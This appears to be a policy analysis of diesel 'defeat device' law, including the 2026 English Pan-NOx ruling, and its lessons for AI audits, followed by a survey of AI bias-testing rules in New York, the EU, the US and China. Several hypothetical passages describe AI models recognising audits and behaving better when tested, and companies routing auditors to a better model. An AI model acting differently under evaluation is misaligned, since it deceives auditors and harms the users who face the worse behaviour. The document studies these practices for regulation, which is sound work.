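- *Conditions in the test.* If the official test substantially includes the conditions, the extra pollution counts in the result and the maker has hidden nothing.
- *Protection.* The vehicle needs the device to avoid damage or an accident.
- *Starting.* The device does no more than the engine needs to start or warm up.

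The law does not require proof that the maker meant to cheat, so the richer fuel mixture in General Motors' Cadillacs could count as a defeat device even though it fixed a real fault.

The rules also help the regulator find out what a device does. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.1809-12 Prohibition of defeat devices*, the EPA may test a car that it suspects has a defeat device in any conditions reasonably expected in normal use. The 2013 edition of the Code requires a carmaker under investigation to show that its design doesn't unnecessarily weaken the emissions controls in those conditions.

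### The EU definition and the Court of Justice

Article 3(10) of EU Regulation 715/2007, the law behind the Euro 5 and Euro 6 limits, closely resembles the American motorcycle rule. It defines a defeat device as an element of design that meets three conditions:

1. It senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed, gear or "any other parameter".
2. It does so "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" part of the emissions controls.
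3. It makes those controls less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal use.

Article 5(2) bans such devices, with exceptions for protecting the engine and operating the vehicle safely, for starting the engine, and for conditions that the approval test substantially includes.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the definition in December 2020, in *CLCV*, a French case about software that recognised the approval test. It held that such software is a defeat device even if the controls occasionally work as well on the road as in the test. It also read the protection exception strictly. Only sudden and exceptional damage counts, so a maker can't justify a device by gradual wear or clogging.

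*GSMB Invest*, decided in July 2022, was a harder case because the software didn't need to recognise a test to pass it. The Volkswagen software recirculated exhaust gas fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres, and the laboratory was always between 20 and 30°C. The court held that "normal use" means the conditions in which Europeans actually drive. Much of Europe is often colder than 15°C, so the software was a defeat device. The court added that the protection exception can't cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year.

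### The English ruling

About 1.6 million diesel car owners sued the manufacturers in England. The first trial on liability examined 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The owners alleged that the cars had roughly 40 defeat devices, and that only about seven of these recognised the test cycle. Most of the others were controls that worked well in test conditions and less well outside them. Nobody alleged that any of the cars had the same device as Volkswagen's.

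Lady Justice Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, ruled on 10 July that a defeat device must sense the test or its boundary. It must also "objectively" operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better in the test than outside it, so worse performance on the road is not enough by itself.

The dispute was about what "purpose" refers to in Article 3(10). Software that reduces exhaust recirculation at 10°C has the purpose of adjusting the controls, and the owners argued that this was enough. Cockerill reasoned that controls can only behave differently compared with something, and that the only plausible comparison is with the test. She also noted that the Danish, Dutch and Romanian versions of the law use words meaning "manipulation device".

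Cockerill's other main argument was practical. Everyone agreed that the law did not require these cars to meet the emissions limits outside the test. But she thought the owners' reading would in effect require makers to meet them in harsher conditions than the test's. A device that cut recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment at −10°C would be unlawful, and makers might face criminal penalties for adjustments nobody had meant as a trick.

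The narrow reading has problems too. Cockerill conceded that a quick reading of the definition favours the owners. A device designed to defeat a test is also hard to justify as protection for the engine, and her only answer was that the exception might be very narrow. Her reading also gives the words about normal use little effect.

Cockerill found further support in the Euro 7 law, which replaces "defeat device" with "manipulation device". But the new definition covers any design element that results in a car breaking the rules on the road while appearing to comply in the test, and it does not mention sensing or purpose. The law's preamble calls for a broad interpretation in line with the Court of Justice's rulings on defeat devices. The newer law therefore seems to help the owners more than the carmakers on this point.

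#### Boundary devices and tuning

Mercedes wanted an even narrower rule that would cover only devices recognising the exact test cycle. Cockerill rejected it because makers could then program a car to recognise conditions slightly wider than the test. She called such a program a "boundary device" and said two signs of one are that its settings lie close to the limits of the test and that there is no good engineering reason to put them there.

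Cockerill was more lenient about tuning a car for the test, which Ford compared to a job applicant giving the strongest possible answer. She accepted that a maker may improve a result if it already knows the car would pass without the improvement. She was less sure about a maker that worked on a special test mode to get the car through and found out only later that the ordinary settings would have passed.

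She also accepted software that recognised the preparations for a test and emptied the car's NOx trap. Emptying it gave every car the same starting point, so the results were easier to repeat. By the same reasoning, an AI company could clear a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations before an audit, provided the auditor also found out how it behaves when that memory is full.

#### The two unlawful devices

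Cockerill found against the carmakers on two devices, which affected three of the 20 cars.

The Mercedes device made the engine warm up more slowly than usual. The car recirculated less exhaust as the engine warmed, so slower warming kept recirculation high. The device depended on air and oil temperatures, air pressure and a timer. At the temperatures allowed in the laboratory, the timer ran slightly longer than the test. Mercedes removed the device with a software update in December 2015.

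The Peugeot-Citroën device split each main injection of fuel in two. It switched on only when seven conditions were met, and these coincided with the fastest part of the test. On the road it ran for one second. Cockerill accepted that the device's primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still found it unlawful because its settings gave the greatest benefit in the test. A judge can therefore infer an unlawful purpose from how a device works, without a confession or an incriminating email.

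### Proving that a device makes a difference

The owners could not show that the Mercedes device reduced the effectiveness of the emissions controls in the sample car. They won that claim under the purpose rule but would have struggled to win it under an effect rule, so a purpose rule isn't always better for the manufacturer.

Cockerill also worked out what would have followed from a wider definition. In a later judgment in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, Mr Justice Constable (2026) records the owners' understanding that 12 of the 20 cars would then have had an unlawful device. But most of the individual allegations would still have failed, according to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). The main reasons were lack of proof and Cockerill's narrow definition of normal driving, which covered temperatures of 3 to 30°C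 and altitudes up to 600 metres. The EU's present road test can be run in colder and hotter conditions and at higher altitudes.

To prove that a device reduces the effectiveness of emission controls, an expert has to compare the car with an otherwise identical one that lacks the device, and nobody has built one. Reading the software is rarely enough, because the car may cut exhaust recirculation while treating the exhaust more heavily downstream. Road tests measure the whole system, but hills, traffic and weather also affect the results. Cockerill called the two methods she preferred the "least worst options". The experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages without settling the question for many of the devices.

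AI auditors can send a model the same request many times, changing one detail, as Karvonen and Marks did with the description of an employer. This gives them an advantage over vehicle testers, who cannot repeat a drive across a city with only the software changed. AI auditors still need access to the service that people actually use, and evidence of what people normally ask it.

### Criticism and appeals

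Leigh Day (2026), one of the owners' law firms, complained that Great Britain could become the only significant place in Europe where carmakers are free to sell cars with these devices. The firm has an interest in a wider definition. The campaign group Mums for Lungs (2026), in *The diesel judgment*, also blamed the result on the narrow definition. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026), in *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, also expects English law to diverge from EU law.

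Cockerill could depart from *GSMB Invest* because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. *CLCV* bound her because it was decided two weeks before the transition period ended. She objected that *GSMB Invest* contained flawed legal reasoning and rested on a factual error by the Austrian court that referred it. Solicitor News' *High Court delivers major ruling in 1.6 million-claim diesel emissions battle* notes that she also had much more detailed technical evidence.

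On 8 October Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal against the ruling, so they have to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers intend to do so (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).

The court had planned to start a compensation trial covering all the lead carmakers on 26 October. In August Constable limited it to Mercedes, reasoning that a decision on how to calculate losses might help settle the other cases. Mercedes has since told the court that it owes the owners nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

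### Four AI examples

None of these laws applies to AI, but they show what an AI version might forbid. The equivalent of the emissions controls would be whatever keeps an AI system within the required standard, such as a filter, an instruction against bias or part of the model's training. The American and EU rules give the same answers in the table, though the American one would require the company to do more of the explaining.

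| Example | Effect rule (US and EU) | Purpose rule (England) |
|---|---|---|
| A company sends auditors' requests to a better model | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A company tunes its model to a published test | Forbidden if users get worse behaviour in normal use | Allowed if the company knew the model would pass anyway; otherwise doubtful |
| A model learns to recognise tests without anyone intending it | Forbidden if it behaves worse in normal use | Probably allowed until the company knows and relies on it |
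| A model does worse in unfamiliar conditions | Usually allowed, but unclear if those conditions are common | Allowed |

*Routing auditors to another model.* The service identifies the auditor and sends its requests to a model that behaves better than the one users get. This is the AI equivalent of Volkswagen's switch. No exception applies, and the company can hardly claim another purpose. The case would be different if the company routed requests by difficulty to save money, and the auditor's happened to be harder than most. An English court would then have to decide whether the company had chosen that rule with the audit in mind.

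A car tuned to a published test can still have a sensor and a line of code that an expert can point to. A language model has no equivalent, because every word of a request can influence its answer. A court could therefore say that any model "senses" a parameter, and the first condition of the EU definition would exclude almost nothing. The effect rule would then apply much more widely to AI than it does to cars.

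Under the English ruling, the company's training records would be important evidence of its purpose. Suppose a model failed a published bias test, and the company's engineers then trained it on similar questions until it passed, without checking how it treated real applicants. The records would suggest that the engineers trained it to pass the test. If the model had passed comfortably before the extra training, the same work would look more like advertising.

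Suppose a hiring model has learned to recognise audits. It shows a gap of 2 percentage points between two groups when a prompt looks like an audit, and 11 points when it looks like an employer's request. Under an effect rule, it doesn't matter how the model came to do this, because applicants face the larger gap.

The answer is less certain in English law. A judge might infer a purpose from how the model works, as Cockerill did with the split injection, but engineers had chosen the injection settings, whereas nobody chose to make this model recognise audits. Cockerill required an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose", which is hard to find in a by-product of training. If the company discovered the problem and then submitted the favourable score without disclosing it, the company itself would have such a purpose.

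Some cars pollute more uphill because the engine works harder. That isn't a defeat device even under the effect rule, because nothing has turned down the emissions controls. Much the same is true of a chatbot that gives poor advice in a rare dialect that barely appeared in its training data. Ferrara's definition likewise excludes mismatches caused by unfamiliar conditions.

It would be different if the company switched off a safety filter in long conversations to save money. The filter is a separate control, conversation length triggers the change, and long conversations are normal use. Cases between these two are difficult because most of a model's good behaviour comes from training, so there is no separate part to switch off. A regulator who wanted to ban poor performance in common conditions would do better to set a performance standard for those conditions than to call the poor performance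 a defeat device.

### Which rule suits AI better

Cockerill's worry about trivial changes at −10°C also applies to an effect rule for AI, because models vary so much with wording that auditors could probably find some ordinary condition in which any of them does slightly worse. But the problem is easier to solve in new legislation than in a court interpreting an old law. A regulator could specify the normal conditions in advance and ignore differences below a set size, such as 3 percentage points in interview rates.

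She also considered a narrow definition less worrying because lawmakers expected emissions tests to become more realistic. If a test covers most normal driving, a car that keeps its emissions low only under test conditions has little opportunity to pollute more. This argument is good when applied to cars that must pass the EU's current road test. It is much weaker for AI audits that use invented questions, where a purpose rule would still allow most of the difference between a system's behaviour in the test and in use.

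A purpose rule is still useful for deciding whom to punish. A company that deceives an auditor deserves a heavier penalty than one that made an honest mistake, even if both harm their users equally. The law could use the effect rule to decide whether a company must correct its product, and reserve the largest fines for companies that meant to mislead.

### Liability when nobody installed anything

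Ferrara proposes that AI law borrow from the way governments enforce emissions rules. A company would be strictly liable for an engineered defeat device, so a regulator would not have to prove fault. Regulators would also compare test results with behaviour in use, and outside parties would have a right to bring cases.

The proposal assigns liability to the operator who installed the device, but in many of the cases Ferrara collects, the device arose through training. Ferrara acknowledges that the law on operators' responsibility would have to be extended to cover these cases, calls this a substantive legal question and leaves it for a later paper.

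There is a reasonable argument for making the developer responsible anyway, because it chose the training, benefits from the good score, and is the only one who can retrain the model. Carmakers can't escape responsibility for an engine computer merely because a supplier such as Bosch wrote its code, and a developer who blames the training is making a similar excuse.

The main argument against strict liability is that it could punish companies for checking whether their models recognise tests. Developers now publish figures on how often their models mention being tested, and most of what outsiders know about commercial models comes from those reports. If the figures could be used to prove an offence, companies would have a reason to stop collecting them. Companies may also be unable to remove a model's ability to recognise tests, since nobody can reliably detect it when the model doesn't mention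 being tested.

A regulator could deal with both problems by separating correction from punishment. Whether or not it was at fault, the developer would have to report any sign that its model behaves better in tests than in use, and either fix the difference or accept a certificate based on the worse result. The regulator would fine a developer that knew of the difference and hid it, or that avoided a required check.

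The EU's road-testing rules contain a possible template for such a check. As Cockerill notes, under a 2016 regulation a whole family of cars fails if collecting data from a car's computer changes its emissions or performance, and the feature responsible automatically counts as a defeat device. The AI equivalent would be to repeat an audit after telling the model it is being tested, as *Value Leakage* did. But automatic failure would be too harsh, because almost all the models in that study would have failed. A large change should instead lead to further testing under ordinary conditions.

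#### Who can sue

The English owners lost on the definition but won a point about liability. Cockerill held that a buyer can sue a carmaker directly for a prohibited defeat device, although the law doesn't expressly say so. The Court of Justice had already ruled in 2023 that EU countries must let buyers claim compensation for damage caused by such devices.

Groups that haven't bought a car may also be able to sue. In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, a German environmental group challenged an authority's approval of Volkswagen software with a temperature window. The Court of Justice held that a country may set conditions on which organisations can sue, but can't bar those that qualify from suing over parts of its environmental law. A similar right in AI law would let a civil rights group challenge a certificate without first finding a rejected applicant willing to go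 to court.

Suing can be expensive. After the carmakers won, they asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs, and the claimants warned that their insurance might not cover them, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*.

Losses are hard to calculate too. One Mercedes owner claims £8,140, the difference between £22,096 for a lawful car and an estimated real value of £13,956. The lower figure is an average of the car's value under three outcomes: the maker repairs it, it stays on the road unrepaired, or it becomes illegal to drive. More than half the claim comes from including the last outcome. A rejected job applicant would have to speculate even more, because she would have to put a price on a lost chance of an interview.

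### Misleading an evaluator under existing law

Ferrara finds that the EU's AI Act, the voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and draft American guidance on medical AI all leave out this kind of comparison between test and use. Some laws prohibit misleading statements, however. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies that answer their requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

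These provisions could apply to a company that secretly routed auditors to a better model and then told an authority that the audit covered the public one. They are a poor fit for a model that has learned to recognise tests, because a developer that accurately reports the model's score without knowing that it recognised the test has made no false statement.

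## What present rules require of AI bias and value tests

Present rules on AI bias and values mostly leave companies to decide how closely a test should match ordinary use. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. The EU's duties for "high-risk" AI systems have been adopted but don't yet apply, and its code for the most powerful general-purpose models is voluntary. US federal agencies set conditions on the language models they buy, and China requires companies to test chatbots before offering them to the public.

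### Which hiring tools New York covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation. Under the city's rules, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer choosing whom to interview gives a tool's score half the weight, and a written test and a recruiter's rating a quarter each. That employer needs an audit, but another that uses the same tool and weights all three equally does not.

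The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer posts a summary on its website and notifies candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

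The law sets no pass mark. The rules include a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. That figure is based on only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. An employer could publish it and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could still sue under other discrimination laws.

### Real applicants in New York's audits

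New York normally requires audits to use "historical data", which employers collected while using the tool to assess real candidates. Auditors may use "test data", such as invented applicants, only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. As written, this rule makes these audits closer to ordinary use than any of the hiring experiments researchers have run with invented prompts.

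The records used in an audit can come from many employers. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own records to the pool, but the rules set no minimum share. Suppose an auditor pools one employer's 250 male and 250 female applicants with 24,750 of each from other companies. The tool selects 30% of men everywhere. It selects 30% of women at the other companies but only 18% at this one. The employer's own impact ratio is 0.60, while the pooled ratio is 0.996.

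Tools that score candidates raise another problem, because the audit compares how many people in each group scored above the median, not how many the employer selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) covers 116 audits from 44 reports that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data was unrelated to hiring. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results contained no information about the tool.

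The law has strict rules on who may be an auditor but gives much less direction on how to conduct the audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which draws on experience of performing these audits, warns that the lack of agreed procedures leads to inconsistent quality and could make auditors liable for false assurance.

Readers also can't tell how much of a report describes the employer that posted it. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. The rules permit shared data, so this may be lawful.

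The rules also don't require a version number. Gerchick and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. Employers must publish a "distribution date", but this is only the day they began using the tool. The researchers couldn't find it for 86% of the audits.

#### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. The rules exclude these applicants from the impact ratios but require the audit to report how many there are. Gerchick and colleagues used that number to calculate how far the ratios could be wrong. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and there are *x* applicants whose sex or race is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

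Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. If those 50 applicants were all women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

If every applicant who didn't answer belonged to the same group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. That assumption is extreme and unlikely to hold. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as those who did answer, the figure fell to 28%.

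### Compliance with the New York law

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. That autumn, 155 students working on the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

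These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer may have no audit because it doesn't use a hiring tool, or because it decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one. Outsiders can't check whether either is true, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers may also publish only flattering results. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.80. In a companion study, some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in court, while fines for a year of violations would total at most $547,500 (365 × $1,500).

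The results look worse in the larger collection, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one of them is below 0.80.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city department that enforces the law had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and 75% of these never reached the department.

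Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had already told city councillors that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and had not received many complaints. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if complaints don't reach the department.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

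Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

The case for New York's approach is that published audits let job seekers avoid biased tools and give employers a reason to buy better ones. The argument holds only if the ratio measures something that matters to applicants.

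In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders point out that an employer who accepts 50 of 100 men and one of two women has a perfect ratio. They also describe a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. If it accepts men and women at the same rate, it is holding women to a higher standard. The arithmetic is sound, though two of the three work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits that use wider data.

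A ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this is the central question in American civil rights law. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would do well in a New York audit if enough people applied.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use, as far as that use requires. A developer selling a screening tool to Portuguese hospitals would struggle to justify testing it only on data from Californian office workers.

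The developer must test the system before sale, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The developer may also test it in real-world conditions. For a hiring tool, the national authority must generally approve the test plan and the people involved must give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions. The test can last six months and be extended once for six more. These conditions protect applicants but make the test less like ordinary use, because applicants know about it and those who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

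After sale, the developer must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The developer must also repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which means either a change in the system's intended purpose or a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and affects the system's compliance. A new model would often qualify. It is less clear whether a new paragraph in an employer's prompt would, even though such a paragraph can produce a large racial gap.

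Developers of hiring tools do the assessment themselves. National authorities can check it afterwards, and EU product law lets them acquire products under a cover identity. An inspector could therefore use a hiring tool while posing as an ordinary customer, although the Act doesn't require any authority to do so.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The main argument for delay was that the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general wording into specific tests were late, so companies would have had to guess what counted as representative data. But job applicants must now wait 16 months longer for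 the protection, and even then a developer will largely define the setting and assess its own product.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. The European Commission published a code in July 2025 to help developers comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

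The code's safety chapter requires developers to ensure the external validity of their evaluations, meaning that the results should be a good guide to how the model behaves outside the evaluation. This is close to the usual meaning of "ecological validity". METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes external validity, alongside internal validity and reproducibility, in a template for company safety policies based on the code.

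Developers must also use "elicitation", which means giving a model tools, better prompts or more computing time to bring out what it can do. According to the summary of this requirement in the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the methods should match both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it, and should minimise deception by the model during the test.

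Those two targets can conflict in a bias audit. The most a model can do in expert hands matters when checking whether it could help build a weapon. But an auditor checking how it screens applicants wants to see what it does for a busy recruiter using the default settings, perhaps with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers only models with "systemic risk" and excludes AI systems, the finished products that people use. Developers must still consider how others might build a model into software. The chapter lists discriminatory bias among the tendencies that can contribute to a systemic risk, but the risks it always requires developers to assess are large-scale ones such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer could therefore follow the chapter carefully without running a bias test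 on job applications.

The code generally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that evaluators can be given access to a version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Such a version is better suited to a search for dangerous abilities than to an audit of its values.

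Evaluators may struggle to get the access they need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) objects that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. It says that outside evaluators often get little information and too little time. The loose wording lets the requirement adapt as evaluation methods improve, but a developer can also use it to justify giving less access.

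### "Unbiased AI" in US government purchasing

The US executive order of July 2025 applies two principles to language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and should acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

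The order gives examples of the behaviour it is meant to prevent, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. An agency that uses a model to summarise history or law has good reason to avoid such errors, whatever its politics.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on what vendors must supply to federal agencies. Vendors must provide at least an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more when they need it, such as information about the system prompt, the model's training or the results of bias evaluations. The guidance discourages them from demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing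 procedures.

This is mostly a disclosure rule. It prescribes no questions or pass mark, so a vendor can't tune its model to an official test. But a vendor can meet the minimum without providing any measurement of how the model behaves in an agency's work. User reports are useful because they come from actual use, although people are more likely to report answers that offend them than slanted answers they agree with.

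The order also lets the government charge a vendor for the cost of removing a model if the government ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to correct the problem. A vendor can't easily predict when that might happen because there is no agreed measure of neutrality.

### China's question banks

China's rules cover generative AI services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must do a safety assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document from February 2024 sets out what the assessment involves and lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy, and content that violates "core socialist values". The document was the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

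The provider builds three sets of questions:

- *General questions.* The set contains at least 2,000 questions that cover all the risks. The provider draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- *Questions to refuse.* The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300, drawn from a set of 500 or more.
- *Questions to answer.* The service may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of the same size, on subjects such as Chinese politics, history and culture.

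The last set is a sensible precaution, because a chatbot could do well on the questions it is supposed to refuse by refusing everything. Value audits elsewhere could use the same design to tell caution from evasiveness.

However, the pass rates are weak evidence of how a service answers in ordinary conversations. A service that gives unacceptable answers to 8% of the general questions will pass that part about 99% of the time. Its users might get unacceptable answers far more or far less often than 8% of the time, depending on what they ask. The document recommends updating the questions about once a month, but a provider that writes its own questions can still predict the test.

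Officials also run their own tests. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that the company's model had failed for unclear reasons. The company made adjustments, partly by guesswork, and passed months later. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that specialised agencies were helping companies prepare. This may make services safer, but it also encourages developers to train for the test.

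The argument for China's system is that it requires a minimum amount of testing before release and makes providers repeat their assessment after important updates. New York requires no new audit when a tool changes, and the American guidance sets no minimum number of test questions. The main criticism of China's system is that much of its test measures obedience to the government's political line.

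### The rules compared

| | New York | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code, general-purpose models | US purchasing | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule define the setting of use? | Hiring and promotion in the city, but audits may pool employers | Yes, through the intended use the developer states | Partly, as the model's expected use | Only as use by federal agencies | No, it mainly lists risks |
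| Can the company predict the test? | Largely, as it uses past records and a published formula | Yes, it designs the test | Mostly, except for outside evaluators' tests | There is no set test | Largely, except for officials' own questions |
| Is the audited version tied to the deployed one? | No | Partly, through reassessment after substantial changes | Partly, through reassessment of the model | Not by a required test | Partly, through reassessment after important updates |
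| Is there testing after release? | Yes, every year | Monitoring by the developer | Monitoring by the developer | User reports | Monitoring by the provider |
| Who chooses the tester? | The employer or vendor | The developer, usually testing its own system | The developer | The vendor supplies the evidence; agencies may ask for more | The provider, though officials also test |

New York's rules draw on the best source of data but are among the weakest at ensuring that the audited version is the one in use. The EU AI Act has the clearest requirement about the setting of use, but that requirement does not yet apply. A regulator could combine the two by requiring audits that use each employer's own records, state the version number, and are repeated after major changes. Small employers would still have to pool their records.

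All five approaches let the company choose or supply most of the evidence. None assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund, as the Gujarat trial did.

### Whose values a test enforces

A government that tests AI for values can use the test to spread its own views. China does this openly. The American order is meant to keep politics out of AI, but its definition of neutrality names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. A developer who wants federal contracts might therefore avoid answers the current administration dislikes, even accurate ones.

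The American order is much narrower than China's rules. It applies to what the government buys, so a company can decline the contract and still sell its chatbot to everyone else. A government is also entitled to care whether its own tools are accurate. But companies often sell one model to many customers, so retraining it for a large buyer could change the answers everyone gets.

This dispute also affects bias audits. New York treats a low impact ratio as a warning about discrimination, whereas the Justice Department now sees guidelines based on such ratios as pressure to discriminate. Both sides could accept the same measurement and still disagree about how an employer should respond.

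A more realistic test won't settle such disagreements, and it could make a government's political test more effective by exposing answers an artificial one would miss. Regulators can at least check whether graders treat opposing views alike. For example, if a chatbot will write a speech for a tax cut, it should write one against it just as readily. This check works for requests to argue a case but not for questions of fact, where the accurate answer may favour one side.
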